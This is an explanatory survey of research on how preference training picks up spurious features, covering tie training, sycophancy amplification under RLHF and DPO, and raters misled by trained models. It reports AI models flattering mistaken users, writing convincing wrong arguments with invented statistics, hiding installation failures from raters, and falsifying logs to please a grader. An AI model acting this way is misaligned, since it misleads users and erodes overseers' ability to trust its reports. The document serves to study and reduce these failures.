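Adding ties has an advantage over adding pairs where the better response has less of the spurious feature. Such pairs keep pushing the feature's weight down after it reaches zero, and too many of them can make the model averse to the feature. Something similar may have happened to the reward models that now penalise length. Ties with balanced labels push the weight towards zero from either side. Random labels are also correct for ties under the Bradley–Terry model, because two equally good responses are equally likely to be preferred. Ordinary data rarely contain such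 comparisons.

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that tie training merely changes the dataset to weaken the spurious correlation, and asked how it would help when labels reflect what looks good to a fallible judge. A co-author agreed that the method changes the dataset, but replied that it is an especially easy way to do so. A developer has to know what the spurious feature is to weaken the correlation directly, but can collect ties just by finding pairs of equally good responses, which will usually differ in many spurious features that nobody has identified.

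The author also conceded that equally good pairs may be hard to find, and that training on ties can't make a model better than the best judgement available. If careful raters identify the ties, training can reduce reliance on what looks good at a glance, but not on anything that fools those raters. The author also maintained that DPO gives weight to looking good even when the preferences perfectly match actual quality. By the calculation above, this happens only if there is also an omitted cause, a wrong functional form or unfinished training.

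Asking the original raters to mark ties could reinforce their bias. Suppose raters value one unit of length as much as half a unit of accuracy. They will call two responses equal when one is a unit longer but half a unit less accurate. Training the model to be indifferent between these responses teaches it the same trade-off between length and accuracy. Ties therefore need a more reliable source of judgement than the comparisons they correct, such as a fact check or a rewrite known to preserve the content. RRM's neutral pairs require no judgement of quality, but their responses usually differ in causal features too, so the theory doesn't cover them.

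### Choosing which ties to add

Some ties are much more useful than others. If a model already gives both responses the same reward, training on the tie changes nothing. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, show that a tie moves the spurious weights of a log-linear policy in proportion to

tanh(m/2) · d,

where m is again the reward gap and d is the difference in spurious features. They first train a model on ordinary comparisons, then use it to choose ties by one of two rules. One rule estimates each tie's effect on the model's overall reliance on spurious features, which requires gradients and an estimate of the curvature of the loss. The other picks the ties with the largest reward gaps, which requires only running the model and its reference on each response. If the spurious differences are normally distributed in the same way as in the training data, the second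 rule is the best possible choice, on average, for someone who can see only the gaps.

They tested both rules on a new version of the hotel task, with a formula again supplying the labels. To give the task an omitted cause, they added to each hotel's value a random component that the description didn't mention. The seven irrelevant fields usually tracked the total value. Without ties, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 30.5% on the reversed test. Adding 500 ties chosen at random from a pool of 2,000 raised this to 74.6%, while adding the 500 with the largest reward gaps raised it to 92.1%. Adding the whole pool raised it to 95.3%.

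A second task used real text from PKU-SafeRLHF, whose labels come from people working with an AI model. The safe response always won, and the researchers inserted blue diamond emojis into both responses, usually more of them into the safe one. Each tie paired a safe response with a copy that had no diamonds. With 500 ties, accuracy on the reversed test was 59.3% for random selection and 68.4% for selection by largest gap. But with all 2,000 ties, accuracy on pairs like the training data fell from 96.1% to 92.6%, because the model relied less on the diamonds, which helped predict the winner in those pairs.

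A model can become more accurate while still relying on a spurious feature. Adding the whole pool of hotel ties to a model already trained on ordinary comparisons raised its accuracy from 73% to 87% when the irrelevant fields were unrelated to value. But its average squared reward gap between equally good hotels also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8, so it was still reacting strongly to the irrelevant fields. The average was only 0.48 for a model trained on comparisons and ties together from the start.

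In both tasks, the researchers built the ties by editing a spurious attribute they had introduced themselves. They haven't yet tested either selection rule on natural preference data, where a developer would first have to find changes that preserve quality.

### Other ways of training on the same data

A developer might also try to avoid spurious features by switching to another training method. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the preferred answers without using the rejected ones, and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which trains it on answers individually marked as good or bad.

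The researchers created nine training sets for maths problems, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints. The labels came from how they constructed the data, not from raters' choices. In one set, correct answers about a document contained an unnecessary date and incorrect answers did not. In another, all the correct maths answers lay between 1 and 5. The pattern appeared in either 10% or 90% of the pairs. Using three sizes of Llama model and three training methods, the researchers trained 162 models and tested them on a wider range of questions. They marked the maths and instruction tasks with fixed rules and the document questions with GPT-4o mini.

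No method was best throughout. On document questions with patterns such as the unnecessary date, supervised fine-tuning often scored about 40–48%, compared with about 30–34% for DPO and KTO. On maths problems, DPO and KTO scored higher at both levels, and their accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly when the pattern became more common. Accuracy suffered most clearly on a document set in which the preferred response was always "no answer", falling sharply between the 10% and 90% versions.

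These scores reflect both how well each method teaches the task and how much it teaches the spurious pattern. For example, supervised fine-tuning's lead on document questions may only mean that it is better at teaching models to answer them. In fact, Shuieh and colleagues report that its accuracy on those questions dropped more sharply as the pattern became more common. Stable accuracy is also weak evidence that a model has ignored the pattern, because an answer with an unnecessary date can still be correct.

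## Agreement with the user, with and without biased raters

Users are often right, so replies that agree with them are often good. A model that learns to agree will therefore do well until a user is mistaken, and agreeing then is sycophancy. People usually attribute sycophancy to the raters, who may like having their beliefs confirmed. Better judgements would address that cause, but a model can also become more sycophantic by training on pairs that no person judged and that contain no visible flattery.

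### What human choices reward

Much of the case against raters goes back to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, kept the human raters' choices, and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features. These included which response was more truthful, which was more polite, and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. Each feature φᵢ is 1 if response A has more of it, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are level. A Bayesian logistic regression then estimated a weight αᵢ for each feature:

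P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σᵢ αᵢφᵢ).

The regression predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone sometimes predicted choices better. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. With β = 0.1, a change of that size would still make the best policy produce the favoured response 11 times as often as an otherwise equal one.

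These weights measure effects on choice only if the features are complete and GPT-4 measured them accurately. If GPT-4 sometimes misjudged which response was more truthful, the weight on agreement could include some of the effect of truthfulness, because users are often right. Sharma and colleagues found similar trends when they refitted the regression with individual features left out, but this check can't reveal errors in the truthfulness labels.

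The more recent *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates users who are right from users who are wrong. It used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. People again chose the preferred responses, in data from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a newer dataset with annotators in five countries. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed with the user more than the other response did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

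| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equally | Less | Gap (points) | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

These results are hard to reconcile with a general human preference for flattery. In HH-RLHF, much of the gap comes from cases where agreement is appropriate, and in Community Alignment there is almost no gap. Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because its voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. But these figures don't control for other differences between responses. The two replies in a Chatbot Arena vote usually come from different models, and the reply that agrees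 more may also be better written.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to favour agreement in general. This is another case of an omitted cause. Suppose users are right 80% of the time and raters, who have no bias towards agreement, pick the accurate response 90% of the time. The agreeing response wins 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of comparisons. A reward model that can't detect whether the user is right will score agreement 1.05 higher on every prompt, including those where the user is wrong.

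### When optimisation raises sycophancy

A reward model that sometimes favours agreement doesn't necessarily make the policy more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model for Claude 2, whose training data combined human judgements of helpfulness with AI judgements of harmlessness. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while some kinds increased during reinforcement learning.

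Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition that decides the direction. Let A(x,y) be 1 if response y endorses the belief expressed in prompt x and 0 if it does not. They define the sycophancy of a policy as its average A on prompts where that belief is false:

S(π) = E over false-belief prompts x of E over y from π of [A(x,y)].

Because the best policy weights each response by e^(r/β), the change in the rate of agreement on any one prompt is

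Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)],

with both quantities computed over the reference model's responses. (The paper uses β for the inverse of the β here.) Agreement increases exactly when agreeing responses have a larger average weight e^(r/β) than correcting ones. When β is large, so that optimisation is weak, the change is approximately Cov(A, r)/β, and its sign depends only on which group has the higher average reward.

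Suppose a user thinks that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and the reference model gives each of these answers a quarter of the time:

| Answer | A | Reward r | e^r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm agreement | 1 | 1.1 | 3.00 |
| Plain agreement | 1 | 0.9 | 2.46 |
| Correction with a clear explanation | 0 | 1.2 | 3.32 |
| Blunt correction | 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

Agreeing answers have an average reward of 1.0 and corrections 0.6, so Cov(A, r) = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. With β = 1, the average weight is 2.446, and the covariance between A and the weight is 1.366 − 0.5 × 2.446 = 0.143. Agreement therefore rises by 0.143/2.446, or about 6 percentage points.

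Stronger optimisation reverses the result, because it favours the single best answer, which is a correction.

| How the answer is produced | Share that agrees with the user |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% |
| Trained policy, β = 10 | 51% |
| Trained policy, β = 1 | 56% |
| Trained policy, β = 0.1 | 29% |
| Best of 2 samples | 50% |
| Best of 4 samples | 31% |

Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, depends only on the order of the rewards. If no two draws tie, the change in agreement is N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than the given one. Draws can repeat in this small example, so the table's figures come from counting the outcomes directly. With the same rewards, training with β = 1 makes this model more sycophantic, while best-of-2 leaves its sycophancy unchanged.

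The increase also depends on how often the reference model already agrees with the user. If it gave agreeing answers only 1% of the time, as it might if it put high probability on the correct answer, training with β = 1 would raise that to just 1.3%, given the same rewards and the same mix within each group.

### From raters to the reward gap

To connect this condition with raters, Shapira and colleagues look at comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. They calculate the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response in each comparison, then take the average. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, this average equals the mean reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues interpret a positive value as a systematic bias in the raters.

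The muscle example has a positive value of 0.4, but most people would not consider its raters biased. They choose the clear correction over warm agreement 52.5% of the time and over plain agreement 57.4% of the time. The average is positive only because the blunt correction loses badly to both. So the statistic includes both the effect of agreement on choice and the effect of whatever else distinguishes the corrections that the reference model happens to write, such as their tone.

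The same difficulty affects the experiments. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and had models write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. They scored the responses with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. When they applied best-of-N to a separate policy, sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. But they used different instructions to produce the two groups of responses, and acknowledge that the scores may reflect an encouraging style.

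They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, since someone with a misconception may favour the answer that shares it. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena both collect ratings from people in the user's role, but nobody has compared these with independent ratings of replies to the same prompts. Using independent raters wouldn't remove the problem entirely. When Sharma and colleagues showed crowd-workers other people's misconceptions and gave them no way to check facts, the workers still sometimes preferred a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception to one that corrected it.

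As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of agreeing responses when the user is wrong:

λ = max{0, β · log(m₁/m₀)},

where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(r/β) for agreeing and correcting responses. In the example with β = 1, λ is log(2.73/2.16) = 0.23, which returns agreement to exactly 50%. With β = 0.1, no penalty is needed. They prove that, among all policies that agree no more than the reference model does, this one is closest to the policy that ordinary training would produce. It leaves any sycophancy that was already in the reference model.

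They have not tested this correction, though they cite an earlier study in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. The correction requires a way to detect agreement and a way to tell when the user is wrong. Without the second, it would also penalize a model for agreeing with users who are right, as happened when Fein and colleagues tried to remove agreement from a reward model's activations.

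The covariance condition holds for any reward, whatever its source. It explains how a reward's bias towards agreement passes to the policy, but it can't show that raters caused the bias.

### Sycophancy from pairs that nobody judged

OLMo 3 is an open language model whose developers published its preference data and its checkpoints from each stage of training. Its DPO stage used no human labels. In about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the response labelled as better and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the other. Nobody compared the two responses, because the developers assumed that the larger model would usually write the better one. GPT-4.1 judged most of the remaining pairs, whose responses came from a pool of 23 models.

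*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer when a user challenged it. The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, and 11 challenges such as "That's wrong! Try again." The 7-billion-parameter version abandoned its answer 12.5% of the time before DPO and 31.6% afterwards. Training on the Qwen pairs alone raised the rate to 38.1%, compared with 21.1% for the pairs judged by GPT-4.1.

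To see how a pair of teacher models could pass on this behaviour, let p_C(y) and p_R(y) be the probabilities that the chosen and rejected teachers write response y. If we see two responses in random order, the probability that the chosen teacher wrote y and the rejected teacher wrote y′ is

σ( log[p_C(y)/p_R(y)] − log[p_C(y′)/p_R(y′)] ).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with r(y) = log[p_C(y)/p_R(y)]. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, DPO would therefore learn

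π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [p_C(y)/p_R(y)]^(1/β).

The student moves towards anything the chosen teacher does more often than the rejected one, whether or not it makes a response better. Qwen3-32B gave way to challenges 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. By the covariance condition, a reward equal to this log-ratio will generally make the student give way more often too.

That argument covers only prompts like those in the training data, which contain almost no challenges to a correct answer, so the student has to generalise from ordinary responses to these challenges. Blank and colleagues tested whether it does by training 15 students on the same prompts with different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving way to such challenges predicted the student's rate with an R² of 0.76 and a correlation of 0.83. When they swapped the labels on the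 original Qwen pairs, the student gave way only 0.6% of the time, but it also became much worse at answering the questions.

Larger models were often more sycophantic, so the student could have been responding to the difference in size or ability. The individual pairs give mixed evidence on this:

| Chosen teacher | Rejected teacher | Chosen teacher gives way | Rejected teacher gives way | Student gives way |
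|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |

In the OLMo-2 family, the smaller model is more sycophantic, and the student became more sycophantic when that model wrote the chosen responses. This favours the explanation that the behaviour itself transfers. The pairing of Qwen3-14B with Qwen3-4B doesn't fit that explanation, because the student's rate of giving way to the user nearly doubled from 12.5% even though the chosen teacher gave way slightly less often than the rejected one. Some other difference between larger and smaller models must also contribute.

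The contrast between the two responses matters more than the chosen response alone. A student that only imitated the chosen responses in the full dataset reached a rate of 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods that learn from both good and bad responses raised the rate at least as much as DPO did.

### Looking for flattery in the data

The pairs might still have rewarded agreement in some less obvious way. To check, Blank and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, rate how strongly each response in all 259,786 pairs endorsed the user's position, without showing it which response was chosen. On average, chosen and rejected responses endorsed the user's position about equally. When only one of the two endorsed it, that response was chosen 87.3% of the time if the user was right and 10.6% if the user was wrong. Across all such pairs, the endorsing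 response was chosen 34.3% of the time, so even a reward model that could not tell whether the user was right would have learned from them to give agreement lower scores.

If the model's ratings are accurate, this is strong evidence that a general reward for agreement did not cause the increase in OLMo 3. Since no person labelled the data, human bias can't have entered through the labels either. These results don't rule out bias among the raters for HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena.

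The researchers also failed to find a small group of harmful examples. They ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between the two responses' internal activations matched the change DPO had made to the model. Removing the top 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy. With random subsets of the Qwen pairs, the sycophancy rate rose gradually from 14.3% for 10,000 pairs to 31.1% for 75,000. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, but nobody has identified what in the text carries it.

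### How much preference training adds

DPO did not make OLMo 3 more sycophantic in every situation. When the user named a particular wrong answer, the model gave way 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards, so the rate had little room to rise. Tülu 3, another open model, gave way to the 11 unspecific challenges less often after its DPO stage (7.0%) than before it (11.4%). The responses in its preference data came from a varied pool of models, and GPT judged them. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

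Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and a third open model, SmolLM3, after each stage of training. On three sycophancy benchmarks, models trained only to imitate example answers scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On one benchmark, where users argue against correct answers to maths and medical questions, DPO raised OLMo 3's score only from 60.5% to 63.8%. The doubling that Blank and colleagues found therefore applies to bare challenges, which the model had mostly resisted before DPO.

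For these models, the results rule out preference training as the main source of sycophancy. They don't test the effect of human raters, because the preference pairs for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 came from models. Other language models also wrote many of the example answers, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and those models may have learned sycophancy from human raters' preferences and passed it on through the answers.

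### What better labels would fix

When raters favour agreement, developers can recruit more representative annotators and reweight the data so that the pressure to agree isn't concentrated in cases where users need correcting, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest. A majority vote would not remove a bias the raters share.

Replacing the raters with a model may not solve the problem, because a model judge can also reward agreement. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or models. However, when Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony, it agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than with rubrics that suppressed those values. They had searched for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes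 reduced it.

Better labels would do little to stop the student from becoming more sycophantic when it trains on the Qwen pairs. The larger model's response usually is better, so experts who checked every pair would confirm most of the labels. The problem arises because the developers used one model to write every preferred response and another to write every rejected one, so anything that distinguishes the two models also predicts the label.

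Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, for example by letting a judge select responses from a large pool. The result for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B suggests that similar rates may not be enough. A developer could instead have one model write both responses in each pair and a judge choose between them. The label then couldn't depend on which model wrote the response, though it would depend on the judge's preferences.

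## Raters persuaded by wrong answers

Suppose a developer tests raters, finds that they judge 70% of responses correctly, and trains a model on their choices. The 70% figure measures their accuracy on the test responses. Training changes the model's responses, and the same raters may make more mistakes on the new ones. If the developer collects comparisons of the new responses, the next reward model will be trained on those mistakes.

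### How selection increases errors

Write Q(y) for the true quality of a response y and e(y) for the rater's error in judging it. The rater responds to apparent quality,

A(y) = Q(y) + e(y).

Unlimited comparisons identify differences in A, which match differences in Q only if the error is the same for every response to a prompt. A policy trained to score well on A can therefore succeed by writing better responses or by writing ones that raters overestimate.

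Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly, and raters approve 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The model now drafts several independent answers to each question and submits one that raters would approve, if any.

| Drafts per question | Raters approve | Answer is correct | Raters approve when the answer is wrong | Raters judge correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 70% |
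| 2 | 84% | 60% | 70% | 68% |
| 4 | 97% | 66% | 94% | 67% |

With four drafts, approval rises by 37 points but correctness by only 16. Raters would still approve 40% of a random sample of wrong answers, so they have not become more gullible, but the wrong answers they now see are mostly ones they find convincing. The average error, A − Q, rises from 0.10 to 0.32, where A is 1 for an approved answer, Q is 1 for a correct one, and each is 0 otherwise.

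Training a policy has the same effect. By the covariance condition from the discussion of sycophancy, weak optimisation of A changes the two averages by about

- true quality: [Var(Q) + Cov(Q, e)] / β
- error: [Var(e) + Cov(Q, e)] / β

In the example, the expressions in brackets equal 0.10 and 0.14, the changes between the first two rows of the table. True quality falls if raters overestimate bad responses so much that Cov(Q, e) is below −Var(Q). If the model can only produce answers of equal quality, Var(Q) is zero and the whole improvement in apparent quality is error.

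In RLHF, a policy that exploits the reward model's errors may write text that any person would reject. It is more likely to mislead people when the reward model's errors closely resemble their own.

### An experiment with real raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with people. Their first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The second used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 official tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its problem's tests.

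They trained 7-billion-parameter models with three sources of reward. For QuALITY, they trained one reward model on people's judgements of answers and arguments and another on users' votes in Chatbot Arena. For APPS, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they used a formula that rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this formula after a pilot study in which people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The formula's results correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between raters and 0.49 between the raters' verdicts and true correctness.

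Raters then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For APPS, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct judgements. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

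| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, people's judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, formula | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the increases in the false positive rate as 24.1% for QuALITY and 18.3% for APPS, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, raters accepted wrong answers about 50–60% more often. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings.

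Raters seemed to try at least as hard after the model was trained as before. On APPS they spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the model's output had changed. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent and contained invented statistics or selective quotations that raters found convincing. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

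Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This is good evidence that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the earlier increase.

The experiment didn't include training a new reward model on the misled raters' judgements, so we don't know how the errors would have developed over further rounds.

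### What the reward model could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and disagreed with Wen and colleagues that their training was standard practice. During training on QuALITY, the policy received only about the first 480 tokens of each story. GPT-4o classified 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set as lacking enough information to determine the answer. Neither reward model received any of the story when it scored the policy's answers.

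Correctness was therefore an omitted cause, and the reward models could reward only features that tend to accompany it, such as a coherent argument. The policy was also close to the case where Var(Q) is zero. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy.

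The criticism is weaker for APPS. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect on raters.

In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say they left the story out of the reward model's inputs deliberately, to simulate people who have no time to check a long source. They add that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that they never explicitly rewarded deception. This defence makes sense for an experiment on what flawed supervision can do, but it is harder to reconcile with the paper's description of its methods as "standard, innocuous practices". An appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but the paper doesn't discuss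 the omission.

The critique casts doubt on how often ordinary RLHF would produce such a model and how large the effect would be. But it doesn't change the human results, which show that raters who could consult the story accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their results don't show that the corrected training avoids misleading people. They argue that a policy must exploit the reward model before it can exploit raters, and they saw no sign that theirs had exploited the reward model, since reward and accuracy rose together. But in the table of drafts above, accuracy also rises while the false positive rate more than doubles. To settle the question, someone would have to show raters the 28% of answers that the retrained model still got wrong.

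Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so this re-run doesn't test models from 2025 or 2026 either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) offers some newer evidence on how models respond to their graders. It compares an early and a late checkpoint from a model's reinforcement learning. The researchers taught copies of each that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The late checkpoint broke promises and falsified logs much more often when taught that the grader rewards finishing the task. The early checkpoint's behaviour depended much less on which version it was taught. These tests measure the model's willingness to deceive, not its success in deceiving a rater.

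### Assertive mistakes

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training could reinforce anything that misled the raters, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any single attribute. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied two attributes directly by giving five language models hidden instructions to respond cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 outputs and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Their pay suggests that they spent about three minutes on each pair of outputs. The researchers carefully checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table excludes refusals.

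| Hidden instruction | Outputs with factual errors, researchers' count | Outputs with factual errors, crowdworkers' count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 4.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 24.6% | 2.2% |
| Simple language | 25.0% | 5.1% |
| Complex language | 18.6% | 4.4% |

Crowdworkers missed most factual errors in every style except the cautious one. They reported the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, although the researchers found errors in these about twice as often as in the cautious outputs. Complex language made little difference to how many errors the crowdworkers reported.

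The instructions changed more than tone. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, and people rated them as less complex. Comparing the two counts accounts for the difference in how many outputs contain errors, but the errors in assertive outputs may also have been harder to spot. The researchers' own counts are rough because they cover only about 60 outputs per style. A cleaner test would keep a false claim fixed and change only the confidence of the surrounding words.

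Asking raters about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem. In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers replies that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Their overall impression of a reply seems to have affected their answers to specific questions about it.

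Overall scores that other raters gave the outputs had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness. If assertiveness increases both approval and the number of errors that raters miss, optimising for approval would tend to increase assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose outputs received similar quality scores. They treat this as preliminary evidence because the models differed in many other ways. The error rates in the table are from 2023 models and are out of date, but people's tendency to trust a confident tone may not have changed.

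### Raters who see only part of the work

The raters in the QuALITY experiment had three minutes, too little time to read a 5,000-token story, so they had to judge an answer from part of the evidence. The problem is greater when a model runs commands and searches websites as an agent and the rater sees only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes this situation mathematically.

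Let s be everything that happened, G(s) its true value to the rater, and o the part that the rater observes. The rater forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened and judges the expected value under that belief:

V(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) · G(s).

The rater's choices then follow the Bradley–Terry formula with V in place of the reward. Ordinary RLHF treats V as the true value, so it trains the policy to produce events that look good to the rater.

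The main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a reported failure −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. When the log doesn't mention the software, raters think there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, so they value such a log at −0.6.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Apparent average value |
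|---|---|---|
| Tries and reports failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries and hides failures | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Doesn't try | 0.0 | −0.6 |

RLHF will teach the assistant to hide failures, even though raters dislike hidden failures more than reported ones. Reporting failures becomes the better strategy only if raters think there is more than an 83% chance that the assistant has hidden a failure when the log shows none.

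Lang and colleagues prove a result for cases where the same events always look the same to the rater. If the policy that looks best is not truly the best, it must differ from the truly best policy in at least one of two ways. It may lead raters to overestimate it more, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. Or it may lower its true value to make raters underestimate it less, which the paper calls overjustification. For example, an assistant overjustifies if it prints a long log that the user doesn't want to prove that it did the work.

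Apparent value equals true value plus overestimation minus underestimation, so a policy that is worse but looks better must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the better one. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates this result as a bound. The worse policy's advantage in evaluation error must be at least its loss in true value. In the example, the advantage is 2.7 and the loss is 0.5.

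### What a model of the rater's beliefs would restore

If the developer knows exactly what raters believe when they see each log, the developer can look for values G that explain the raters' choices given those beliefs, instead of treating V as the truth. More than one G may still fit, because any change to G that averages to zero under the raters' beliefs for every log leaves all the choices the same.

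For example, a successful installation looks the same to raters whether or not the assistant switched off error messages first. If raters think both cases are equally likely and value what they see at 6, they may value success at 6 in each case. But their choices fit equally well if they value success at 0 with error messages on and 12 with them off, since the average is also 6. A learner that infers the second set of values will train the assistant to switch off error messages, even if it models the raters' beliefs perfectly.

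Lang and colleagues call the set of such undetectable changes the ambiguity. G has to be a sum of rewards for the individual states the system passes through, and sometimes no undetectable change has that form, so the ambiguity vanishes. This happens in their example with the unwanted long log. When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the raters' beliefs cause only small mistakes about G.

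The researchers tested the idea in four versions of the installation examples, using a formula to generate the raters' choices. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while learning with the correct belief model found it in three versions. They attributed one of these three successes to luck, because the choices left some ambiguity.

People don't form probabilities over every possible sequence of computer states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe both events and beliefs by a list of features. If λ(s) lists how strongly each feature is truly present, ε(o) how strongly the rater believes it is present, and R how much the rater values each one, then

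- true value = λ(s) · R
- the rater's feedback = ε(o) · R

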